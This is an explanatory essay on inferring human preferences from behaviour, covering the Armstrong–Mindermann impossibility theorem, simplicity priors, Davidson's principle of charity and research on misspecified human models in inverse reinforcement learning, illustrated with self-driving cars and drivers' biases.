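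A driver who follows a fixed rule and wants nothing can't make a mistake, and neither can one whose goal is to do whatever they do. A driver who always takes the worst action makes a mistake every time. None of these descriptions helps an engineer find the specific situations where the driver errs.

### What not knowing the goal can cost

A car that serves its owner might try to drive in a way that is acceptable under every possible goal. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that limits how well this can work. They studied agents that receive a possibly false reward signal, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the same bound applies when an agent observes possibly irrational behaviour.

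The bound is on regret, the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one for a reward function. Whatever policy the car follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. If the car's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the car earns −V and the best achievable total is −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half of that. If the best total is 10, the worst is 0, and the car earns 6, its regret is 4 under R and 6 under −R. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when the car earns 5, which gives a regret of 5 under both.

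This is a worst-case bound, and it doesn't measure how likely the damaging reward function is. The proof also requires that the negative of every reward function remain possible. This version of the bound therefore doesn't apply if an engineer can safely assume that owners don't want to be late and crash. But the engineer can't derive that assumption from the observed driving.

### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

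When several theories fit the same data, many scientists follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not eliminate the degenerate decompositions, even though they look contrived. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of it.

A program that generates the simplest decomposition of a driver's policy needs only one more instruction, "apply D to R", to generate the policy itself. It then needs only a few more instructions to generate a degenerate decomposition. For the fixed rule, these add "ignore the reward function" and set the reward to zero. If the simplest decomposition takes a million bits and all the added instructions take 100, the fixed rule takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

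A sensible decomposition and its reverse are also about equally complex, because reversing a decomposition takes only two minus signs. Similarly, many motion planners minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and the calculation is the same. If someone removed the labels from such a program, nobody could tell from its structure whether the numbers were costs to avoid or rewards that the program was failing to collect.

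Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the fixed rule still does well when a measure also counts a program's running time, because the rule runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the account in which the driver wants nothing, while penalising only complicated decision procedures favours the one in which the driver wants to do whatever they do. Even if the reward function and the decision procedure had to be about equally complex, a decomposition could combine a fixed rule in some situations with a tailor-made reward in others.

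These results don't quite show that Occam's razor would favour a degenerate decomposition. In its usual mathematical form, each additional bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability, so 100 additional bits make it about 10³⁰ times less likely. A degenerate decomposition can be nearly as simple as the simplest one and still be far less probable. If the sensible decomposition were the simplest, Occam's razor would strongly favour it over the fixed rule, but it might be only a few bits simpler than its own reverse, or no simpler at all.

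### The part that remains a conjecture

To close this gap, Armstrong and Mindermann need the reasonable decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and offer mostly qualitative arguments.

A sensible decomposition of behaviour into preferences and errors contains a lot of detail about the errors. It determines how much the person loses in each situation by not acting optimally. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete decomposition would have to include the size of each such effect. For a driver, this would include how much they exaggerate a 5% risk and whether they exaggerate it more in the rain.

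Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected-utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who chooses one way of separating error from preference therefore adds information that isn't in the behaviour, including information about their own culture and history. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

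These are good reasons to think that the sensible decomposition is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program that generates the person's policy, and that policy is complex too. Suppose that a driver's brain represents a goal and passes it through a biased decision procedure. The shortest description of the driving may then be a description of that goal and procedure. The fixed-rule decomposition would have to contain both, plus an instruction to ignore the reward function, so it would be slightly longer.

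It's equally possible that the brain has no clean division between preferences and errors. The shortest description of a driver might have many interacting parts, such as habits, fears and reflexes, and people would have to decide which of them to treat as goals. A habit of leaving a wide gap, for example, could count as a preference or an error. This seems a better reason to doubt Occam's razor than the amount of detail involved, because even a perfect description of the brain might not separate preferences from errors the way people do.

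A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS 2018 submission criticised the same step. A theorem in the draft assumed a large gap in complexity, and the reviewer objected that the draft didn't justify this assumption or put an upper limit on the constants involved. If the constants are large, an enormous number of decompositions count as "among the simplest", and the result means little. The reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the score, but still thought the regret bound added little to the earlier theorem. The later version credits that theorem to Everitt and colleagues and presents the complexity claim as a conjecture, but it still relies on intuition for how large the constants may be.

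Another reviewer complained that the draft had no experiments with people, and pointed out that existing methods perform well even though they may not recover the true reward. The proof that every goal fits every policy needs no experiments, but the conjecture is about human judgement, so evidence could support or weaken it. The point about performance is fair when an engineer wants a car to drive like an expert, but it's less reassuring when the car is supposed to avoid the expert's mistakes.

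### Simplicity in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible decomposition of a particular driver, which would make that decomposition the simplest by far. Switching between two languages changes complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions that build the degenerate decompositions are short.

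This qualification weakens the theorem less than it might seem. "She wants to save time but exaggerates small risks" is a short sentence in English because English speakers already share an understanding of what people want and how they go wrong. An engineer could build the same understanding into a programming language and then apply Occam's razor, but the language would already contain the assumptions that the observer was missing.

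A related objection is that the same argument would also count against physics. Physicists split what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature and the initial conditions. They too could construct degenerate theories, such as a law stating that everything happens as it does, with blank initial conditions. Physicists don't worry about such theories, so perhaps engineers shouldn't worry about theirs.

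In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but the choice doesn't matter because both make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI would act very differently depending on which one it used. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. The person may want coffee, or may wish to drink less of it but be unable to wake up without it. An odder account treats not taking heroin as a mistake, since people who try it often behave as if they want more.

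Armstrong's reply explains why the choice matters more for preferences than for physics. It raises the question of why anyone should act on the simpler of two accounts that fit equally well, though it doesn't prove that the simpler one is wrong. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), which covers decisions more generally, describes the relevance of Occam's razor to such choices as "not evident". If a car acts on the shorter explanation and its owner turns out to have been mistaken all along, the explanation's brevity won't make up for the harm.

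### How people judge each other's mistakes

People routinely judge that someone else has made a mistake, and they often agree with each other. A passenger who sees the driver brake for a plastic bag will probably assume that the driver mistook it for something solid. This agreement would be hard to explain if there were no way to tell errors from preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that observing behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they concern what counts as a mistake or a plausible goal. One example is "Nobody wants to brake for a plastic bag". But agreement doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct. A community that admired speed, for example, might agree that every cautious driver was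 making a mistake.

Asking a driver whether an action was a mistake still requires assumptions, because speech is behaviour too. When a driver says "I thought it was a rock", most passengers consider the matter settled, but they are assuming that the driver is sincere and remembers correctly. These assumptions about how the driver's mind produces actions are reasonable, and weaker than the ones passengers would need without asking.

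Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate how natural such assumptions feel. Alice has a hand that only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, and she calls his bet. If she wants money, she has probably reasoned that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she may have inferred from his confidence that he does hold them. These two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. We would usually try to find out which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, just as the observer at the yellow light removed the ticket. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this test already relies on many normative assumptions, such as that Alice's goal stays the same from one hand to the next.

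They also suggest looking at the procedure inside Alice's head. If she were a computer program with a variable for the probability of winning, reading the code might show whether she calls when that probability is high or when it is low. But the reader would have to be sure that the variable represents that probability, and human brains have no labelled variables.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner has "no regret", roughly that their average loss compared with the best fixed strategy eventually disappears, the observer can identify the learner's preferred action in each situation, but generally not how the remaining actions compare. Also assuming noisy rationality gives guarantees about the whole reward function, but real people don't fully satisfy that assumption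 because it requires them to know exactly how valuable each action is. With only the weaker assumption, the observer could learn that an experienced driver prefers stopping at the yellow light, but not whether that preference is worth $1 or $1,000.

### How much a car needs to know

The theorem matters most to someone who wants to recover everything a person values and have a machine pursue it without further guidance. A car needs only an adequate estimate of what its owner wants from a trip, and it can improve that estimate as it goes, asking the owner when the answer matters. Its engineers can also rule out most absurd goals from the start.

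If the car only has to predict what an oncoming driver will do, the driver's next move can prove the prediction wrong. A car that acts for its owner gets no such correction when it mistakes an error for a goal, because the owner has always driven that way and may not complain. A narrower task therefore requires fewer assumptions, and makes many of them uncontroversial, but it still requires some. Everyone agrees that drivers want to avoid crashes, but people can disagree about whether a driver who always leaves a three-second gap is too cautious. An assistance system that adjusts the gap has to assume an answer.

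### Davidson and the presumption of rationality

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in language. When a speaker of an unknown language accepts a sentence as true, that acceptance depends on both what the speaker believes and what the sentence means, and the listener knows neither. Donald Davidson called the acceptance a "vector of two forces". A driver's policy similarly depends on both a reward function and a decision procedure.

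Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, develops an idea from W. V. Quine. Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that the listener has to presume both that the speaker is largely rational and that the speaker's beliefs about the surroundings are largely true. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever a rabbit runs past, the listener can then infer that the sentence is probably about rabbits.

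According to Ludwig, the presumption of rationality is more than a useful guess, because we can't attribute even one belief to someone without attributing many others that fit with it. Someone who thinks there is a gun in the drawer must also think that drawers open and have space inside. If we found no coherence in what something did, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs and desires. We can therefore identify mistakes only in someone whose thoughts and actions mostly make sense.

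Ludwig defends this view against psychologists who claim that experiments show people are irrational. In one task, participants see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, and have to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. They should turn over the E and the 4, but many turn over the E and the 5. To call this a mistake, the experimenter has to assume that the participants understood the question and were trying to answer it. Similarly, to call a driver's stop at a yellow light a mistake, an observer has to assume that the driver recognises traffic lights, knows what the brake does and is trying to get somewhere.

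Charity rules out several of the absurd decompositions, because someone who wants nothing, or who always does the opposite of what they want, isn't largely rational. But a driver whose only goal is to do exactly what they do is perfectly rational. To exclude this driver, the interpreter also has to assume that people want recognisable things, which is an assumption about the reward function. Davidson's interpreter assumes something like this, because in practice they look for what would be reasonable by their own standards, allowing for differences in position and interests.

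Armstrong and Mindermann would regard charity as one more normative assumption, while Davidson thought that nobody could interpret anyone without it. Both can be right, because an assumption can be unavoidable and still not follow from the data. According to Lepore's *Conceptual schemes* (1998), Davidson's method forces the interpreter to conclude that a speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own. An interpreter who follows this method can't cite that conclusion as independent evidence that the speaker is rational.

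Ludwig also doubts that Davidson can justify presuming that every possible speaker has true beliefs. He suggests relying more modestly on what we know about human beings and on the fact that the people we interpret have bodies and surroundings similar to ours. The philosopher António Zilhão likewise finds Quine's requirement of empathy more realistic than Davidson's view of people as rational agents. Empathy also has a practical advantage in interpreting drivers, because an empathetic observer expects them to make the mistakes the observer would make, such as misjudging how much time a higher speed saves. An observer who presumes rationality has to treat each mistake as an exception.

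According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine and Davidson both held that there is never a unique correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Charity can leave several explanations open for the behaviour of the driver at the yellow light. The driver might overweight a 5% risk, dislike running red lights or misjudge how often the light changes. In each case, the driver is largely rational and wants things that we can easily understand. To decide between these explanations, an observer needs more specific assumptions, for example that a quirk stays the same from one light to the next and that a 5% chance ought to count as 5%.

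## What a wrong model of error does to the inferred goals

Any assumption about a driver's errors that is specific enough to determine what she wants can be wrong. Suppose a driver waiting to turn left wants at least four seconds before the next oncoming car arrives. She underestimates the time, as people usually do in laboratory tests, and perceives only 80% of it. A five-second gap looks like four seconds to her, so she accepts gaps of five seconds or more. A self-driving car that assumes she perceives time accurately will infer that she wants at least five seconds.

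Researchers call it misspecification when the car assumes a different decision procedure from the one the driver follows. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the car has to assume some procedure, but published answers seem to conflict on how much harm a slightly wrong one does.

### The driver who sees 80% of the gap

If the driver wants a gap of G seconds and perceives a fraction k of the true time, she accepts true gaps of G/k or more. The car can learn only this ratio from her turns. If the shortest gap she accepts is five seconds, the car infers that she wants five seconds when it assumes k = 1, 4.5 seconds when it assumes k = 0.9, and four seconds when it assumes k = 0.8.

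The car still predicts her correctly as long as her perception stays the same, because a driver who wants five seconds and sees accurately accepts the same gaps she does.

The mistake matters once the car makes the turn for her. In heavy traffic, with oncoming cars arriving at random and two seconds apart on average, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is 2(e^(T/2) − 1) − T. The wait is about 9 seconds for a four-second gap and 17 for a five-second one, so the car nearly doubles her wait to add a second she never asked for. This assumes she wants four real seconds, for safety. If she wants to feel comfortable instead, the car is right to wait for five, because a real four-second gap will look like 3.2 seconds to her from the passenger seat.

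The self-driving car's predictions fail when her perception changes. Suppose she buys a car with a display that shows the true time to the next oncoming vehicle, and she now accepts four-second gaps. A self-driving car 4.5 seconds away predicts that she will wait, but she turns in front of it. At dusk, she may perceive gaps as only 70% of their true length and refuse any under 5.7 seconds. A self-driving car that predicts she will take a 5.3-second gap will be wrong again, though this time the error only causes a delay.

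A bias that varies with the situation can also lead the car to infer a motive the driver doesn't have. If she underestimates how long cars will take to reach her but judges motorcycles accurately, she will leave five seconds in front of cars and four in front of motorcycles. The car may conclude that she cares less about motorcyclists.

### A wrong rationality coefficient

An error in β, the rationality coefficient, does much less damage. Suppose a driver stops at a certain kind of yellow light 73% of the time. Under noisy rationality, β times the difference in reward is then 1. A car that assumes β = 1 infers that stopping is worth 1 unit more to her than going. If it assumes β = 2, it infers half a unit, and if it assumes β = 0.5, it infers 2 units. Every other difference in her reward function shrinks or grows by the same factor, so the car still ranks her options correctly and makes the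 same predictions.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for sequences of decisions. In an appendix on misspecified experts, they show that a person with a different β from the assumed one acts exactly like a person with the assumed β and a rescaled reward function. They also bound the resulting loss:

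loss ≤ (true β / assumed β − 1)² × K

The bound on the loss is 0.04 K if the true β is 20% higher than assumed and 0.01 K if it is 10% higher, where K depends on the environment and the person's goals. More demonstrations don't remove this loss, because the learner in this setting also acts with some randomness and copies how noisy the expert was. A car that always takes the action with the highest inferred reward loses nothing from the rescaling.

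The scale of the inferred values matters when a car weighs one person's wishes against another's. Suppose two passengers both value a quiet road at 1 unit, but one has β = 1 and chooses it 73% of the time, while the other has β = 3 and chooses it 95% of the time. A car that assumes β = 1 for both will infer that the steadier passenger values the quiet road three times as much.

### What it means to survive a wrong model

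In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate ask which wrong assumptions about how a person makes decisions still let a learning algorithm infer the person's reward function. They consider an algorithm with unlimited data that finds a reward function that would produce exactly the person's policy under the assumed decision procedure. The assumption is robust to a particular mismatch if every reward function the algorithm could find is equivalent to the true one.

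An inferred reward function can be equivalent to the true one by either of two standards. The weaker requires the two functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. A function that meets only the weaker standard is enough to find the best way to drive for the car's owner on these roads, but it may not correctly predict which of two imperfect options the owner would prefer.

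The assumption that people are perfectly optimal is not robust to any mismatch, even by the weaker standard. The assumption of noisy rationality is more robust, because it preserves the optimal policies as long as the real person takes every action with some probability and takes the best action most often in every situation. A bias that exceeds the 50% limit violates this condition, as when a driver stops at most yellow lights even though going is better. The driver who turns down every 4.5-second gap also violates it.

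By the stricter standard, a noisy-rationality model can have the wrong β, but the rest of the model must be right and the person's β must be the same in every situation. Suppose that saving a minute is worth 2 units to a driver and avoiding a speed bump is worth 1.5. At a confusing junction, where her β is 0.5, she takes the faster road 73% of the time. On a quiet street, where her β is 1, she avoids the bump 82% of the time. A car that assumes β = 1 everywhere will infer that saving a minute is worth only 1 unit to her and avoiding a bump is worth 1.5. It still identifies her best choice in both places, but if a new route saves a minute and adds a bump, the car will wrongly advise against it.

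The other common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. If this model is wrong, the inferred reward preserves the full ranking only when the error is in the weight of that bonus. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this result and adds that it holds however the person's weight depends on their reward function.

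### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

Engineers also have to assume the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a discount rate for later rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models tolerates an error in either, however small. They find the discount-rate result surprising because researchers often choose that rate somewhat arbitrarily.

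The proof uses rewards that cancel each other out. For example, a driver can go home directly or through a tunnel, and the direct road is better for her by 5 units. The car assumes that she values a reward one step later at 90% of its amount. An altered reward function adds 900 for entering the tunnel and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 90% these changes cancel (900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0), so the original and altered functions fit her driving equally well. But if her true rate is 89%, they don't cancel (900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10), and the altered function makes the tunnel better by 5. The car may infer a reward function that fits all the data but favors the wrong route at her true discount rate. A smaller error in the rate has the same effect if the added rewards are larger.

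Two reward functions that fit equally well under a wrong model of the dynamics can also give different values under the correct one. Suppose the model assumes that braking on ice stops a car before the line half the time, and that braking is worth 1 unit to the driver on average. One reward function that fits gives 1 unit for either outcome. Another gives 551 for stopping and −549 for sliding over the line, which also averages 1. If the true chance of stopping is 49%, braking is still worth 1 under the first function but −10 under the second.

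These examples show that the inferred goals can be wrong, and Skalse and Abate measure how wrong in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Their distance between two reward functions ranges from 0, when the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when the functions rank them in opposite orders. To compute it, they remove the differences that can't affect the ranking, scale both functions to the same size and take half the straight-line distance between them. A small distance guarantees that someone who follows one reward function will lose little as measured by the other. Almost all pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

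With any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred goals and the driver's true goals. In the worst case, the inferred goals are therefore no closer to the true ones than goals picked at random.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the policy itself, whatever the cause. A driver who slightly prefers stopping may stop 51% of the time, and one who slightly prefers going may stop 49% of the time. Because these policies are nearly the same, a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. They acknowledge that this is harmless if the driver hardly cares, but they prove that requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem. A reward function can be large and still leave the driver nearly indifferent, because large rewards can cancel out, as they did in the tunnel.

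These theorems prove what can happen, but not how often. An engineer would reject a reward function that adds 900 for entering a tunnel and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. The weighted sums common in driving research usually exclude such functions from the start. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may remove the bad cases, but point out that the true reward function must be among those that remain.

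Rare crashes cause a similar problem even when the rewards are ordinary. Suppose turning now saves a driver 1 unit of time, and she turns because she believes the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000, but the car's model of her puts that belief at 1 in 10,000. From her turn, the car infers that she considers a crash less bad than losing 10,000 units of time, when she may consider it as bad as losing nearly 100,000. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001, but the car may underestimate her aversion to a crash by a factor of ten.

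### When the error stays in proportion

In the misperceived-gap example, the car infers the driver's preference more accurately as its model of the driver's error improves. Its estimate is off by a full second if it assumes k = 1, by half a second if it assumes 0.9, and by a quarter of a second if it assumes 0.85. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) looks for conditions under which this holds in general.

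Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case of their own. When actions are continuous, like the position of a steering wheel, then for any set of recordings there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose goals the algorithm gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the policy only at the exact actions in the recordings. In their illustration, a person with one extreme goal is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose an action within a narrow range around the recorded one. The range can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems fair, since nobody's habits depend on what a researcher happened to record.

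To rule out such cases, they assume that the policy is "strongly log-concave" in the weights of the reward function. Roughly, as a weight increases, the logarithm of an action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c. An action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. They then prove that

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × mismatch

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Under this condition, a more accurate model lowers the limit on the error.

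The limit is less useful when the curvature c is small. For a noisily rational choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. If a driver stops 73% of the time, the curvature is 0.20 and the error is at most about 10 times the mismatch. If the driver stops 99% of the time, the curvature is 0.01 and the factor rises to about 200. Someone who nearly always does the same thing reveals little about how strongly they prefer it, so a small error in the model can greatly change the inferred preference.

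Hong and colleagues also bound the mismatch for two particular biases. For a wrong discount rate, it is at most proportional to the error in the rate. For false beliefs about the dynamics, it is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in beliefs / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. This seems to contradict the theorems of Skalse and Abate, but Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits the data best, which excludes the cancelling rewards in the tunnel. Their formula also becomes useless when the stakes are high. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a crash that costs 100,000, the error about rare crashes described above gives a limit of 7,200. A mismatch that large would allow the person to behave in almost any way.

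Skalse and Abate object to the assumption of a single best fit, which most real problems violate. They also call log-concavity opaque and say that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Another objection is that the measure of error doesn't track changes in preferences. Doubling every weight counts as a large error even though it leaves a driver's preferences unchanged. Reversing the signs of a set of very small weights counts as a small error even though it reverses the preferences. An engineer would need to fix the scale of the weights before relying on the limit.

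### Simulated pilots and ten real ones

Hong and colleagues tested their theory on simulated people before real ones. In three small grid worlds, the simulated people had to choose between a nearby reward and a larger one beyond dangerous squares, and their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In a version of Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues had used, simulated pilots misjudged the power of their thrusters or were still learning to fly, and the algorithm had to infer where they were trying to land. In all the tests, the error in the inferred goal grew gradually with the mismatch between the assumed model and the simulated person's behavior.

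They then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly optimal pilot and mixed in more and more of the imitated play. The closer the model came to the players, the more accurately the algorithm inferred the landing site.

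The result is encouraging but limited. By the end of the process, the model matches the imitated players by design, so the error was bound to become small, but its steady fall along the way is informative. The combined play of ten people may not resemble that of any one of them, and the goal was a single number that the researchers already knew.

Engineers also can't improve a driver model by blending it with the correct one, since they don't have the correct one. They usually correct one bias at a time, which can make the inference worse. Suppose a driver wants a one-second margin after completing a turn that takes three seconds. She perceives only 80% of the true gap, but she also thinks the turn takes two seconds. She therefore waits for a gap that looks three seconds long to her and is actually 3.75. A car that models neither bias infers a margin of 0.75 seconds. A car that corrects only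 for her perception calculates that the gap looked like three seconds to her, subtracts three for the turn and infers that she wants no margin.

This is consistent with the limit that Hong and colleagues proved, because they judge a model by how closely it reproduces behaviour. Given her true margin of one second, the car that ignores both biases expects her to accept gaps of four seconds, and the car that corrects only her perception expects five. The second model is more realistic, but its prediction is further from what she does. Adding a well-documented bias to a driver model therefore doesn't necessarily improve it.

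### Biases that reveal more than rational driving

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased people's goals are often easier to infer than rational people's when the car knows their bias. They simulated people with eight kinds of departure from rational planning, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because researchers don't know a real person's reward function and so can't check whether an algorithm has inferred it correctly.

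The study measured error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the algorithm gives to the true reward function after watching the person, so lower is better. The first tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm knew each person's bias exactly. For seven of the eight kinds of bias, 30 observed actions revealed more about the goal at some strength of bias than a perfectly rational person's actions did. Tests on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes in it gave similar results.

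The exception was what they call prospect bias, in which people feel large gains and losses less than proportionally and may weigh losses more heavily than gains. Unlike cumulative prospect theory, it doesn't distort probabilities, so we can't tell from this result whether overweighting a 5% risk makes a driver's preferences easier or harder to infer.

The comparison also favours the biases, since Chan and colleagues picked the most informative strength of each one. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. For the bias about control, the most informative setting was one at which people underestimated their control over events, the reverse of the well-known illusion of control.

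Biased behaviour can be more informative than unbiased behaviour because it varies more with the person's goals. Chan and colleagues show this in a simulated merge with four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four, so an algorithm inferring the reward function from the driver's behaviour learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot.

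| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Random errors can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational driver always stops at the yellow light, whether stopping is worth 1 unit more than going or 3. With β = 1, the driver stops 73% of the time if the difference is 1 unit and 95% if it is 3, so an observer can infer from the slips how much stopping matters. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems noisily rational behaviour fully reveals the goal, while rational behaviour reveals nothing about it. Their proof assumes that the observer has the driver's whole policy, and a car that sees only a few stops will learn much less.

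### Knowing roughly which bias it is

A car's model of a driver's bias is rarely exact. When Chan and colleagues modelled everyone as noisily rational, the algorithm's inferences became much worse, both in the random problems and in the merge. The harm was far greater than any difference between one correctly modelled bias and another. In some cases, keeping the initial guess would have been better than using the person's behaviour to update it. With four equally likely goals, that guess has a log loss of 1.39, while an inference from a wrong model that gives the true goal a probability of 5% has a log loss of 3.0.

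In their grid example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning made a similar error with Banerjee and colleagues' simulated driver, who overlooked ice.

The algorithm didn't need a perfect model, however. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noisy rationality. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others discounted the future too steeply. Even when the algorithm assumed the wrong one of these two kinds of short-sightedness, it inferred people's goals better than it did by assuming noisy rationality.

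This result is compatible with the theorem that no standard model tolerates the slightest error in the discount rate, because the two studies considered different possible goals. Chan and colleagues allowed 64 reward functions in the random problems, each with modest rewards in just three situations, so huge rewards that cancel each other out were impossible. They also averaged over many people, while Skalse and Abate considered the worst case among all possible reward functions. Real drivers' goals vary more than those 64 reward functions but are much less strange than the tunnel example, so a roughly correct model will probably give roughly correct goals in ordinary driving. That is less certain for rare, severe crashes, where a small error about the driver's beliefs can change the inferred goal tenfold.

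None of these results comes from people driving. The only human data come from ten people's landings in a computer game, where the researchers set the goal. To run a similar test on the road, researchers would need to know the drivers' goals from something other than their driving.

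## Evidence and assumptions that can separate error from preference

A driving instructor who tells a learner to stop with the front bumper at the line doesn't have to infer what the learner wants. If the learner tries to comply but keeps stopping a metre past the line, the extra metre is an error. A car that only watches traffic has to infer what drivers want, but engineers can give it more evidence. They can set the driver's goal, change the situation, ask the driver questions, or wait until the driver has more experience. The impossibility theorem still holds, because each kind of evidence separates error from preference only when combined with a normative assumption.

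### Tasks with known goals

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's decision procedure from data instead of choosing one in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. An observer who had already seen the student underestimate other tasks could make a better guess.

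Both algorithms assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They represent the decision procedure as a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure resembles a planning calculation. The network receives a map and a reward function and produces a policy.

The first algorithm needs tasks with known goals. It trains the network on 7,000 maps with known reward functions until the network's policies match the person's. It then keeps the network fixed and, for 1,000 other maps, adjusts the reward function until the network again produces the person's policy.

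The second algorithm works without known goals by assuming that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour. Without this starting point, the algorithm can infer the reverse of the person's goals. When Shah and colleagues left it out, planning with the inferred goals earned close to 0% of the possible reward.

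They tested the algorithms on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid. Six kinds made no random errors: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two subject to temptation, and two who misjudged how reliably their moves would work. The other six were the same people with random errors added. The table shows how much of the maximum reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred goals.

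| How the algorithm models the person | People without noise | People with noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts from near-optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

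On average, both algorithms beat a network with a fixed assumption about behaviour, but mainly because each fixed assumption did poorly on one of the two groups. For people without noise, neither algorithm improved on assuming optimal behaviour. For noisy people, the algorithm that started from near-optimality did barely better than assuming noisy rationality, while the one given known goals raised the score from 85% to 92%.

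The network was also a weakness because it only approximates planning. For people who never make random errors, an exact calculation scored higher than either algorithm, even though it wrongly assumed that the biased people were optimal. Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning lowers the score more than learning the bias raises it. The table supports this for people who never make random errors, but the exact calculation scored only 48% on people who do.

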